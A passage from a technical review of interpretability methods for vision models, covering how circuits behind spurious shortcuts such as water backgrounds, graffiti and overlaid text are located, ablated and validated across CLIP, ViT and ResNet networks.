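A large weight can be misleading, because the vectors of two unrelated features may overlap even if the features are never active together. Chen, Li and Peng therefore multiply the weight by how often both are active:

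adjusted weight = (share of cases in which s and t are both active) × w(s → t)

A connection with w = 2 gets an adjusted weight of 0.06 if the two features it links are active together in 3 percent of cases, while one with w = 0.5 gets 0.2 if its features are active together in 40 percent.

To check the weights, they ablated the ten concepts with the largest adjusted weights for each of 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22. It fell only to 0.48 when they chose concepts by unadjusted weight and to 0.50 when they chose by co-activation alone. Accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.44 in a ViT trained on labels and from 0.76 to 0.62 in DINO. Removing random concepts had little effect in any of the three networks. They also used gradients to build circuits for particular images. These circuits were more faithful than ones built from sparse autoencoders of the same size, by about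 24 percent on average for CLIP.

A transcoder only approximates the network. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on CLIP and ran the network with their predictions in place of the MLP outputs. The table shows the accuracy of a ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide, on two 100-class datasets.

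| MLP outputs replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| Class token only, all 12 layers | 61.7% | 80.9% |
| All tokens, last five layers | 62.1% | 80.4% |
| All tokens, all 12 layers | 51.1% | 68.9% |

The method is weakest on patch tokens in the early layers, where small errors accumulate from layer to layer. That is also where a network first detects a lake or a patch of graffiti. The good results for the class token do not address these errors, because in that experiment the patch tokens still went through the original MLPs. Ordinary transcoders, which predict only their own layer's output, did slightly better in the hardest case, at 53.9 and 70.1 percent.

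### Flagging strong connections to rare features

Chen, Li and Peng use the weights to search for shortcuts without knowing the cue in advance. For a given class, they find the class concept, which is the concept that most influences the class score. They collect images of the class from ImageNet and two other photo collections, and measure how often each earlier concept is active together with the class concept. They call an earlier concept spurious if its connection to the class concept is strong but the two are seldom active together, causal if the connection is strong and the two are often active together, and non-discriminative if the two are often active together but the connection is weak.

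In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the rule flagged graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars and a bird feeder as a shortcut for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues found the same shortcuts in a different network, but Chen, Li and Peng report only these two classes. They do not estimate how many known shortcuts the rule would miss or how many harmless concepts it would flag across ImageNet.

The rule depends on the cue being rare. Only about 30 percent of the hummingbird training images show a feeder or part of one. In Waterbirds, however, a network that relied on the water would have a strong connection between two concepts that nearly always occur together, and the rule would label water as causal. Collecting images from several sources helps if the link between cue and class exists in only one dataset, but most photographs of ducks show water wherever they come from. The rule could also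 make the opposite error when a core feature is rare. For example, if the network recognises hummingbirds partly by a spread tail that few photographs show, the rule could flag the tail as spurious.

Another problem is that the adjusted weight already includes how often the two concepts occur together, so a rare concept can have a high adjusted weight only if its unadjusted weight is very large. But a large unadjusted weight between concepts that seldom occur together is also a sign of accidental overlap, which the adjustment was meant to screen out. The rule therefore only identifies candidates, and someone still has to look at the images that activate a flagged concept and ablate that concept to see whether the network uses it.

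### Removing background features from CLIP

The Waterbirds experiment in the same paper used a different procedure because the cue was known. Chen, Li and Peng trained a linear classifier on the output of CLIP's ViT-B/32, then extracted one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits recognise birds and features in only one represent the background, and they replaced the background features with their average activity. The table shows the accuracy on the two groups they report. SpLiCE is an earlier method that describes CLIP's output with words, so that a person can remove those related to land, such as "bamboo" and "forest".

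| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Sparse autoencoder, BatchTopK variant | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random concepts removed | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The large gain for waterbirds on land comes from the choice of concepts, since removing the same number of random concepts made the result much worse. But sorting images by background also partly sorts them by bird. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85 percent of the images with water show waterbirds, and 98 percent of those with land show landbirds. A feature for webbed feet would therefore tend to appear only in the water circuit, where it would be mistaken for background and removed. Balancing the images by bird would prevent this, but Chen, Li and Peng do not mention doing so.

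Both reported groups also have land backgrounds, so the pattern in the last row could come from a change that pushed all predictions towards "waterbird". Such a change would help waterbirds on land and slightly hurt landbirds on land. The random ablation caused a similar shift, but towards "landbird". Accuracy for landbirds on water should rise if the ablation removed the influence of the background, and fall if it only favoured "waterbird".

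### Pruning connections one at a time

Vi-CD, the method of Żukowska and colleagues, does not need an autoencoder or transcoder. Its nodes are the network's own heads and MLPs, plus the input and the class scores. A connection from u to v is the part of v's input that comes from u. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can change what v receives from u without changing what any other unit receives from it:

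input to v = sum over earlier units u of (u's output on the original image if the connection is in the circuit, or u's output on the edited image if it is not)

For a class circuit, the edited image shows the same scene with the object painted out. The search adapts an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues developed for language models:

1. Take 128 images of a class that the network classifies correctly, and pair each with its edited version.
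2. Start with every connection in the circuit.
3. Switch one connection to its value from the edited images and measure the change in the class score.
4. If the change is smaller than a threshold, remove the connection for good. Otherwise, switch it back.
5. Move on to the next connection, leaving the earlier ones removed.

Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold separately for each class, so that the circuit keeps more than 80 percent of the network's performance.

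A full graph would be too large to search this way, because every head receives input from every earlier unit. Vi-CD therefore gives all the heads in a layer one shared input node, while each head keeps its own output. For a ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads, this reduces the number of connections from 11,611 to 2,041, if each head in the full graph counts as a single receiver. However, the circuit no longer shows which head in a layer used the information from a connection.

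### How faithful and how stable the pruned circuits are

Żukowska and colleagues tested the circuits on OpenCLIP and on a ViT-B trained on labels. They compared Vi-CD with two faster methods from work on language models. EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, and EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps between the edited and original images. On the ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept about 200 connections, fewer than 10 percent of the total, and classified almost as well as the full network. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and EAP was little better than removing connections at random.

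Part of this gap may come from the gradients. Kim and colleagues found that correcting them raised the faithfulness of feature circuits in a ViT from 74 to 94 percent, but none of the methods in the comparison used such a correction. The measure of faithfulness is also generous because it is the accuracy on images of the target class alone, so a circuit that raised the "zebra" score for any image would be right on every picture of a zebra. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes, and the merged circuit could tell the classes apart without further training.

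They also searched for the same circuit 20 times, each time with a different sample of 128 images. Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60 to 80 percent of the connections found in either. About a third of all connections appeared in at least 90 percent of the runs. Using more images made the circuits more consistent.

Żukowska and colleagues take the variation as evidence that the network contains redundant pathways. If either of two connections can carry the same signal, removing one has little effect, so the search drops whichever it tests first and keeps the other. The order of testing and small differences between samples determine which connection ends up in the circuit. Connections from attention heads were the least stable, which matters for shortcuts because information about the background reaches the class token only through heads. A connection missing from one circuit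 may therefore still carry the cue.

*Certified Circuits* repeats the circuit search on random subsets of the images and leaves a component undecided when the results vary too much. It guarantees that its other decisions would not change if someone added or removed a limited number of images. This guarantee covers only changes to the images, so the search could still consistently miss a redundant pathway.

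### Tracing the path of misleading words

For misleading text, Żukowska and colleagues treated the image with the word as the original and the same image without it as the edited version. Of the 29 words they tried, they extracted circuits for 13 that often misled OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32.

Instead of deleting the circuit, they weakened the text signal in it. For each unit that sends a connection in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its output with and without the word, which gives a direction v. During classification, they removed part of the output along that direction:

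new output = output − α × max(0, c) × v, where c = (output · v) / (v · v)

With α = 1, this removes the output's component along v, unless that component points the opposite way. The table shows ImageNet results averaged over the words. "Misled" is the share of images that the network assigned to the class named by the word.

| Text on the image | Misled, before | Misled, after | Accuracy with text, before | Accuracy with text, after | Accuracy without text, before | Accuracy without text, after |
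|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 34.7% | 50.0% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% | 1.6% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 34.4% | 45.0% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

The researchers set α to the strength that reduced the share of misled images by 90 percent, so the informative results are in the accuracy columns. For large and small words, most of the lost accuracy came back, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by just over one point. For words around the border, it fell by seven points. As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to an equal number of connections outside the circuit. This reduced the share of misled images only after accuracy had fallen sharply, so the chosen connections matter.

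Weakening only the connections into early layers was often enough. The text-reading heads that Hufe and colleagues found are in the second half of the network. The two results are compatible because those heads write to the class token, while Żukowska and colleagues also changed the patch tokens. The early layers may recognise the word in the patches where it appears, and later heads may then copy it to the class token. Interrupting either step would reduce the error.

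### What each method leaves out

| | Residual replacement model | Cross-layer transcoders | Vi-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Sparse features of the residual stream | Sparse features that imitate the MLPs | Heads and MLPs |
| Attention | Only through gradients | Missing from the weights, and only through gradients for single images | Each head has its own output but shares its input |
| How the cue gets identified | A person names the features | A person names the features, or sorts the images by cue | The image pair isolates it |
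| Preparation | 12 to 14 hours of autoencoder training per network on one GPU | Transcoder training on 250 million tokens | None |
| Cost of a circuit | A few seconds per image | Little for weights, more for single images | At least one patched run per connection |

Attention is the most serious omission for background shortcuts. A transcoder's weights connect features within the same token, but a lake and a duck usually occupy different patches. Graffiti is easier because the same patch can show both the paint and the freight car. Kim and colleagues' circuits include the effect of attention, since the gradients pass through it, but averaging over tokens hides where the information came from and which heads moved it. Vi-CD identifies the heads but not the information they carry, so a connection from a head to an MLP could transmit the colour of the water, the outline of the duck or both.

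A person has to label a feature as representing graffiti, and the label depends on which images that person sees. A feature that is most active on graffiti may also respond weakly to other bright, irregular patterns, including useful ones. Vi-CD does not require labels for its units, but the researchers have to know the cue well enough to edit it out of the images.

Vi-CD's class circuits leave out the background by design, so tracing the Waterbirds shortcut would require image pairs that differ only in the background. Żukowska and colleagues did not try this.

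## Testing whether the located circuit produces the shortcut

A search method returns a set of units whether or not the network relies on a shortcut. To show that a candidate circuit produces the shortcut, researchers have to intervene on it and check that the shortcut cue's influence on the output changes as predicted. This requires paired images that differ only in the cue.

### The checks, in order

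1. Remove the circuit and measure the cue effect again. The score difference between paired images should shrink, and fewer predictions should flip when the cue changes.
2. Check that the network still recognises the core feature in every class.
3. Remove equally many random units from the same layers, with similar activity. The cue effect should barely change.
4. Repeat the test on images that played no part in the search, and repeat the whole search on a network trained from another random seed.
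5. Run the network on an image without the cue, but give the circuit the values it has on the partner image with the cue. The shortcut should return, although no pixel has changed.

Accuracy on the majority groups should fall somewhat when a shortcut disappears, because the cue was helping there. Accuracy averaged over both backgrounds is a better measure of how well the network recognises the core feature, the bird. If every test bird appears once on land and once on water, a classifier that reads only the background gets exactly half the images right. The average should be computed for each class, since an overall average can hide damage to one of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) scored units by the largest accuracy drop in any single class for this reason.

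Channel numbers do not correspond between a network and its retrained version, so one compares the effects of their circuits, not their lists of channels.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A network classifies 1,000 landbirds and 1,000 waterbirds, each pasted once onto land and once onto water. Three searches propose circuits A, B and C, each with 12 channels from the same layers. The random control is the average over 200 sets of 12 channels with similar activity.

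| | Intact network | Random control removed | A removed | B removed | C removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land, accuracy | 98% | 98% | 94% | 62% | 96% |
| Landbirds on water, accuracy | 80% | 79% | 91% | 57% | 72% |
| Waterbirds on water, accuracy | 95% | 94% | 87% | 58% | 97% |
| Waterbirds on land, accuracy | 65% | 65% | 82% | 52% | 74% |
| Predictions that flip when the background is swapped | 25% | 25% | 5% | 9% | 25% |
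| Predictions that flip when only these channels get their values from the other background | – | 1% | 21% | 2% | 2% |

Circuit A passes the test. With it removed, swapping the background flips 5 percent of predictions instead of 25, while removing random channels leaves that rate unchanged. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy on the majority groups by 4 and 8 points, but accuracy averaged over both backgrounds rises from 89 to 92.5 percent for landbirds and from 80 to 84.5 percent for waterbirds. Inserting the values the circuit takes on the other background flips nearly as many predictions as swapping the background.

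Removing B also makes the network look less biased, because the network can then hardly classify anything. Accuracy in all four groups falls towards 50 percent, the level of guessing. The background therefore has less effect on the predictions, so the share of flips drops to 9 percent and the gap between the best and worst groups shrinks from 33 points to 10.

Removing C raises worst-group accuracy from 65 to 72 percent. However, both waterbird groups improved and both landbird groups got worse, which is the sign of a shifted decision threshold. If the removal adds a constant c to the waterbird score of every image, c cancels within each pair:

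(score on water + c) − (score on land + c) = score on water − score on land

The background is as influential as before.

Shifts of this kind can produce large gains in real networks. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) multiplied each class's score by a fixed factor, chosen on validation images with group labels, without changing the network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5 to 82.8 percent for a ResNet-18 on CelebA and from 76.3 to 81.6 percent for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. A gain in worst-group accuracy after an ablation is therefore weak evidence by itself that the circuit produces the shortcut, especially on CelebA. A fair comparison would also tune the intact network's threshold.

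### What counts as a fair random control

Removing units at random sometimes improves accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that accuracy rose when some filters of a VGG-19 were removed. Several of the circuit-finding methods above were tested against a random control, but often with only a few random sets.

*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) shows why a few random control sets are not enough. Removing 140 selected channels from an image-denoising network reduced a measure of its response to a visual illusion by 43.8 percent. Removing a random set of 140 channels reduced it by 4.7 percent on average across 500 sets, but the effects of 95 percent of the sets ranged from a 21.4 percent increase to a 28.2 percent reduction. The selected channels had an unusually large effect (p = 0.008), but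 a comparison with only one random set could have greatly overstated or understated the difference.

The number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. With n sets, the smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.003 for the 320 sets in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a study of a language model. In that study, a few random sets included neurons essential to the network, and the spread across sets kept growing as the researchers drew more. Ranking the circuit among the random sets is therefore safer than counting standard deviations.

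Matching by activity matters because zeroing a strongly active channel disturbs the next layer more, whatever the channel represents. Even a well-matched control does not show that a circuit is specific to one behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models and tested them on separate examples:

necessity = (accuracy with random units removed − accuracy with the circuit removed) / accuracy of the intact model

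Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs scored well on most tasks, but removing a circuit found for another task did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. The difference was 0.7 points with one search method and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task, though the neurons in them varied greatly from example to example. For a shortcut, the equivalent control is to remove a circuit found in the same way for a different cue.

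### Which value to put in place of the original

Ablation results depend on the replacement value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. If a unit has the value a on an image and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then inserting v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

At λ = 1 the unit keeps its own value, at 0 it carries no information about the difference between the two images, and at −1 it has the partner's value. Take a channel that is 3 on every water background and 1 on every land background:

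| Replacement | Value inserted | Dose on a water image | Dose on a land image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Average over the Waterbirds training set | about 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average over equal numbers of land and water images | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the partner image | 1 or 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Value from a random training image | 3 in about 26% of cases, otherwise 1 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

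Zeroing this channel makes every image look more like land than any real land image does, so it doesn't remove the background signal. If the channel feeds the waterbird score, the model will classify waterbirds on land less accurately, and a researcher might conclude that the channel had been helping with those images. Replacing the channel's value with the ordinary training average leaves half of the land signal in place, and only the balanced average removes the cue from both land and water images.

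A replacement value can also put the network into a state that real images never produce. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested this on registers, extra tokens that some Vision Transformers carry alongside the patches. Setting the registers of a small DINOv3 network to zero cut classification accuracy from 62.0 to 25.4 percent. Replacing them with their average, with noise of the same mean and variance, or with another image's registers left accuracy at 62.0 to 62.1 percent. Classification therefore required plausible register values, but they did not have to come from the same image. Replacing class tokens with their average, however, was as destructive as zeroing them.

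*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing channels in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 did less damage than setting them to their average, perhaps because such channels are often near zero anyway.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information a unit carried, from spoofing, the harm done by false information inserted in its place. To reduce spoofing, they replace the unit's output with the constant that disturbs the network's predictions least. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2-small, this constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero, 33 percent as much as its average output, and 18 percent as much as values from random inputs. Most of the importance measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing.

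*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that one language-model circuit's faithfulness score changed with the replacement value, with whether units or connections were ablated, and with the number of prompts averaged. A shortcut circuit that passes only when its units are set to zero should therefore not count as faithful. Replacing them with their values on the partner image and with their average over a balanced set of images should lead to the same conclusion.

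### When removal changes nothing

A real shortcut circuit can fail the removal test if other units carry the same signal, just as removing one of two redundant cues from a picture can leave the score unchanged. Inserting the circuit's values into an image without the cue can still add the full effect, so running both tests helps to identify redundancy:

| Removing the circuit reduces the cue effect | Inserting its values restores the cue effect | Likely explanation |
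|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The circuit carries most of the cue's effect |
| No | Yes | Other units carry the same signal, and either route is enough |
| Yes | No | The circuit is needed but works only together with other units |
| No | No | The signal takes another route, or the circuit is one of several small contributors |

When removing a circuit doesn't change the output, redundancy can explain the result only if the cue affects the output, and nobody has shown that it does in the chest X-ray classifiers.

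There is some evidence of redundancy in Vision Transformers. *SHViT* (2024) switched off heads in a small DeiT and found that many in the later layers were redundant, whereas removing early heads reduced accuracy more. When units are redundant, removing them together can do far more damage than the sum of their individual effects. In GPT-2-small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main name-supplying heads together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as that sum. As a control, they chose from 5,000 random sets of three heads the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in the damage they caused. Removing those sets did not reveal the backups, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

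Researchers disagree about what backups do before anyone removes anything. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they are already active and push against the main signal. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, changed the dose on the neurons carrying the verdict, and measured 81 directions in later layers. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict rose or fell roughly in a straight line:

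contribution = constant + γ × λ

In 52 cases γ was negative, so the direction opposed the verdict less as the signal weakened. On this account, apparent repair is a weakening of opposition that was already there. A dormant unit would instead show no change until the signal fell below some level. Patching a shortcut circuit at several strengths, rather than only switching it off, would distinguish the two explanations.

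### When an inserted value takes an unnatural route

The insertion test can also mislead, because a patched activation may combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's normal activations fill a circle of radius r, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it may activate a pathway that real inputs never use, so that the network gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

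In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how easily interventions succeed through pathways that are normally inactive. They planted such pathways in four language models, checked that they were silent on all the test prompts, and switched them off to see which interventions had depended on them. Distance from normal activations was a poor way to identify these interventions. On a task about pronouns, they tended to be closer to normal activations than the others. Searches that trained a direction to flip the answer were especially vulnerable. On the same task, 81 to 100 percent of their successes came mainly from the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range.

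The risk in ordinary networks appears smaller. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30 percent did for one kind of trained search on a grammar task. Plain patching of channels or heads is therefore safer than patching a direction optimised to produce the shortcut.

Liu and Chen's check would also work on an image classifier. An experimenter would insert the circuit's water values into a land image, hold every later unit within the range it has on real images with the same prediction, and see whether the prediction still flips. The check often misses pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

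### Circuits that change with the images

As Żukowska and colleagues' repeated searches showed, the circuit one finds depends partly on the sample of images. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues developed *Certified Circuits* to identify which units a search would choose even if someone changed the images slightly. Their method wraps around any search algorithm and uses randomised smoothing, a technique that turns agreement among many randomly altered runs into a guarantee. For image classifiers, it works as follows:

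1. Take 50 images of a class and make 1,000 copies of the set, deleting each image from each copy with probability 0.6.
2. Run the search on every copy. The main experiments score channels by their relevance to the class and keep the top fraction in each layer.
3. Include a channel if more than 95 percent of the runs select it, and exclude it if more than 95 percent reject it. A statistical margin allows for the limited number of runs.
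4. Leave the remaining channels undecided and drop them from the circuit.

The guarantee follows from simple counting. Suppose someone replaces one image. In 60 percent of the copies that image is missing anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40 percent of the runs. A channel selected in more than 95 percent of runs must still be selected in more than 55 percent, which is a majority. With two replaced images, both are missing from only 36 percent of the copies. The channel's share could fall to 31 percent, so the guarantee ends at one change. In general, with deletion probability p and threshold τ, it covers r changes as long as

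pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

The paper's theorem states that a certified decision stays the same on the changed dataset. The proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same, which is slightly weaker. A channel whose share of the vote fell from 96 to 56 percent would keep its majority but miss the 95 percent threshold, so a new run could leave it undecided.

Anani and colleagues tested ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and the language model GPT-2-small. The table shows ResNet-101 results for 100 ImageNet classes, or six for OOD-CV. Each accuracy is the best over all circuit sizes, with every channel outside the circuit set to zero.

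| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred photographs) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |

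A circuit that is 94 percent accurate where the full network is 7 percent accurate is suspicious, because each circuit was given only images of its own class, as in the Vi-CD experiments, and one that simply favoured that class would score well. Circuit C in the constructed example has the same problem, which only images of other classes would reveal. The ImageNet row also reuses the images from the search. On ViT-B/16, certified and ordinary circuits differed by about 2 points at most, so the large gains are specific to the ResNets.

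The stability results are more convincing. Across 40 repetitions with different random deletions, two certified circuits for the same class shared on average 97 percent of the channels found in either. All the repetitions used one trained network, so they don't test whether the circuits would stay the same after retraining. With more images, the guarantee can cover more changes. With 1,000 images per class, circuits certified against 59 changes still beat the ordinary circuits, while with 50 images such strict settings left almost nothing to search. Certification took only 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary search, because the method computes each image's scores once.

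Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes spurious cues. In the circuit for digital watches, the undecided channels responded mostly to hands and wrists, and the certified ones to watch faces. But the method certifies channels that are selected consistently across copies of the dataset, and these can include shortcuts. If 95 percent of waterbird images show water, so will most images in nearly every copy, and a water channel could easily be certified. A channel for a rare cue, such as the hummingbirds' feeder, is more likely to be dropped even if the network relies on it. One could certify a shortcut circuit by applying the method to a search over image pairs that differ only in the cue, deleting whole pairs at random.

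### What an intervention allows one to conclude

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers have powerful ways to intervene on networks but no shared rules for inferring mechanisms from the results, and they propose several. Every result depends on how it was measured, and the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, is itself a hypothesis. The network may not use the information a unit represents, and a unit that affects the output could be doing any of several jobs. Knowing each unit's job does not reveal how the units depend on one another, and an explanation should be retested under new conditions.

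The paper supports the argument with cases from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbed other regions, so its effect did not show what the silenced region does on its own. Inferring what a network's registers do by zeroing them is a similar mistake.

Removal and insertion tests support narrower claims than the necessity and sufficiency that papers on circuits usually report. A successful removal test shows that the cue effect shrinks on the tested images, with the chosen replacement values, while the other units respond as they do. The test can understate a circuit's importance if a backup takes over, and overstate it if the replacement values are unnatural. An insertion test leaves the rest of the network running. If giving circuit A its activations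 from an image with a water background changes a landbird prediction to waterbird, A is sufficient given the layers that use its output. Showing that A produces the shortcut alone would require ablating everything else, which raises the problem of replacement values again for thousands more units.

Neither test identifies what A does. It might detect water, pass on a signal from earlier layers, or connect water to the waterbird label. Removing A and training a probe to predict the background from later layers can help distinguish these explanations. If the probe fails, A was the main source of background information for those layers. If it succeeds, A more likely connects the background to the label, as Yeo and colleagues concluded about their shortcut heads in CLIP.

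## How far a finding carries from one architecture to another

Removal and insertion tests support a circuit only in the trained network on which they were run. Researchers who report that a finding "transfers" to another architecture may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the same method can be applied there, that the shortcut is found in a comparable place, or that the second network turns the cue into a class score by the same steps.

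| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method works on both architectures | The same procedure shrinks the cue effect in both, and a random control does not |
| The shortcut sits in a comparable place | The same cue, training data and pretraining, a common scale of depth, and a difference between architectures no larger than the difference between two training runs of one network |
| The same mechanism implements it | Circuits traced in both networks, and interventions that would give different results if the steps differed |

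### Editing one weight in the last layer

A method that works only on the last layer has the best chance of running everywhere. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues' method is an extreme case. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025), they weaken a shortcut by changing one weight per class:

1. Copy the network and give the copy a new last layer that predicts the cue, such as a water or land background. Train only that layer.
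2. For each connection into the new layer, add up the activations and the sizes of the gradients over the images of each class.
3. Score the connection for the cue, using the formula below.
4. Take the connection with the highest score and change the corresponding weight in the original network.

score = (entropy of gradients across classes / entropy of activations across classes) × gradient for the cue × activation for the cue

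The entropy of the activations is low if the connection is active mainly for one class, so dividing by it favours connections that belong to the cue alone. With w for the old weight and S for the sum of the squares of the other weights into the same class, the edit is:

new weight = r × (−(S + 1) / w) + (1 − r) × w

At r = 1, the edit rotates the plane that separates the class from the rest by 90 degrees, and smaller values of r rotate it less. If w is 0.1 and S is 0.8, the full replacement is −18, and even r = 0.01 gives about −0.08. The edit therefore makes a neuron that used to support the class count against it, rather than only silencing it.

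| Network | Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Gap to average, before | Gap to average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 24.4 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA (blond hair) | 48.8% | 84.9% | 47.1 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50 | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 62.1% | 78.3% | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 89.30% | 93.55% | 7.45 | 2.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | CelebA (grey hair) | 94.10% | 95.42% | 3.30 | 1.66 |

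The edit helped both architectures, but the ViT made far fewer worst-group errors to begin with. On Waterbirds, the edit removed about 72 percent of the ResNet's worst-group errors and 40 percent of the ViT's. The two CelebA results are not comparable, because the ViT study used grey hair as the label, which was less strongly linked to gender.

Hakemi and colleagues list the method as needing no group labels, but they raise r until average accuracy suffers or a different group becomes the worst, which requires knowing each group's accuracy. They also did not test the edited networks on paired images. In a ResNet, the activations that reach the last layer are never negative, so lowering a neuron's weight for a class lowers that class's score on every image where the neuron is active. Part of the gain may therefore come from a shifted threshold, an effect that Seo and Han found to be large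 on CelebA.

### Why channel and head scores are harder to move

The last layer is the one place where a VGG, a ResNet and a ViT do the same thing. Each multiplies a vector by a weight matrix:

class score = w · h + b

The only difference is where h comes from, since it holds channel averages in a ResNet and the class token in a ViT. Methods that use only h, the weights and the gradients therefore apply to both without changes, as does the whitening step that Holstege and colleagues use before fitting a linear classifier. Whitening also has the advantage that its result does not depend on the coordinates used for h. The single-weight edit does depend on them, because it needs one coordinate that follows the cue closely.

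A network may have no neuron devoted to the shortcut. Le and colleagues found neurons devoted to the calibration patch in a ResNet-18 but none in a ViT-B/16. Hakemi and colleagues found a similar limit in a small network that sorted digits into odd and even. Their edit could remove nine of the ten digits but not the 3, and they suggest that the 3 shares all its features with the 8. The edit still worked on the ViT, which is consistent with one neuron loosely tied to the background offsetting the combined effect of many others. Its success is not evidence that the shortcut sits in that neuron.

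Earlier in the network, the units differ. A convolutional channel maps where a pattern occurs, while an attention head moves information between tokens, so a VGG has no counterpart to the entropy of a head's attention. Even among transformers, Muhumuza and Kalenzi could reuse only their method for finding heads that attend to stamped text, and they had to search each network's heads again.

Researchers comparing neurons across architectures have to decide what counts as a neuron. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of how neuroscientists compare networks with brains, notes that a ViT has no standard set of neurons. The paper treats each pair of token and coordinate as a neuron, which gives up to 197 × 768 = 151,296 units, and keeps 2,000 of them. A study that counted only the 768 coordinates, or the neurons inside the MLPs, would be comparing different things,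 even though it also called them neurons.

### Whether the shortcut sits in the same place

The best evidence, from Tsoy and Konstantinov, suggests that a shortcut's location does not carry over between architectures. The same digit cue entered mainly in the fourth of six blocks in a fine-tuned VGG-11 and in the first six transformer layers of DeiT-Ti. Le and colleagues' neuron scores also differed between a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16.

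Neither comparison measures circuits, and depth is an awkward scale for comparing architectures. A table may put the last two convolutional layers of a VGG in the same block as three transformer layers, but the two groups do different amounts of computation. In a ViT, any token can receive information from any other in the first layer, whereas convolutions pass it between neighbouring positions, layer by layer. So even if a lake changed the score at the same relative depth in both networks, the reasons might differ.

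### Features that several networks share

Two networks can use the same mechanism only if they have similar features. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for matching units in ResNet-50s, Vision Transformers and image generators. For each pair of units, the researchers resized the activation maps to match and computed their correlation over all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. Including positions makes the test stricter, because the units must respond to the same part of an image, not just to the same images. The search typically found about 50 shared concepts, including contours, colours and object parts, though the networks have thousands of units.

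One example comes close to a shortcut. For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish, the shared units responded to the fish but also to a person's head, hand and shirt. Several networks evidently represent a possible spurious cue, the angler's hand, in matching units, but the researchers did not test whether any classifier used it to recognise the fish. A later study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), matched units across models of different sizes, but its vision examples pair one kind of transformer with another.

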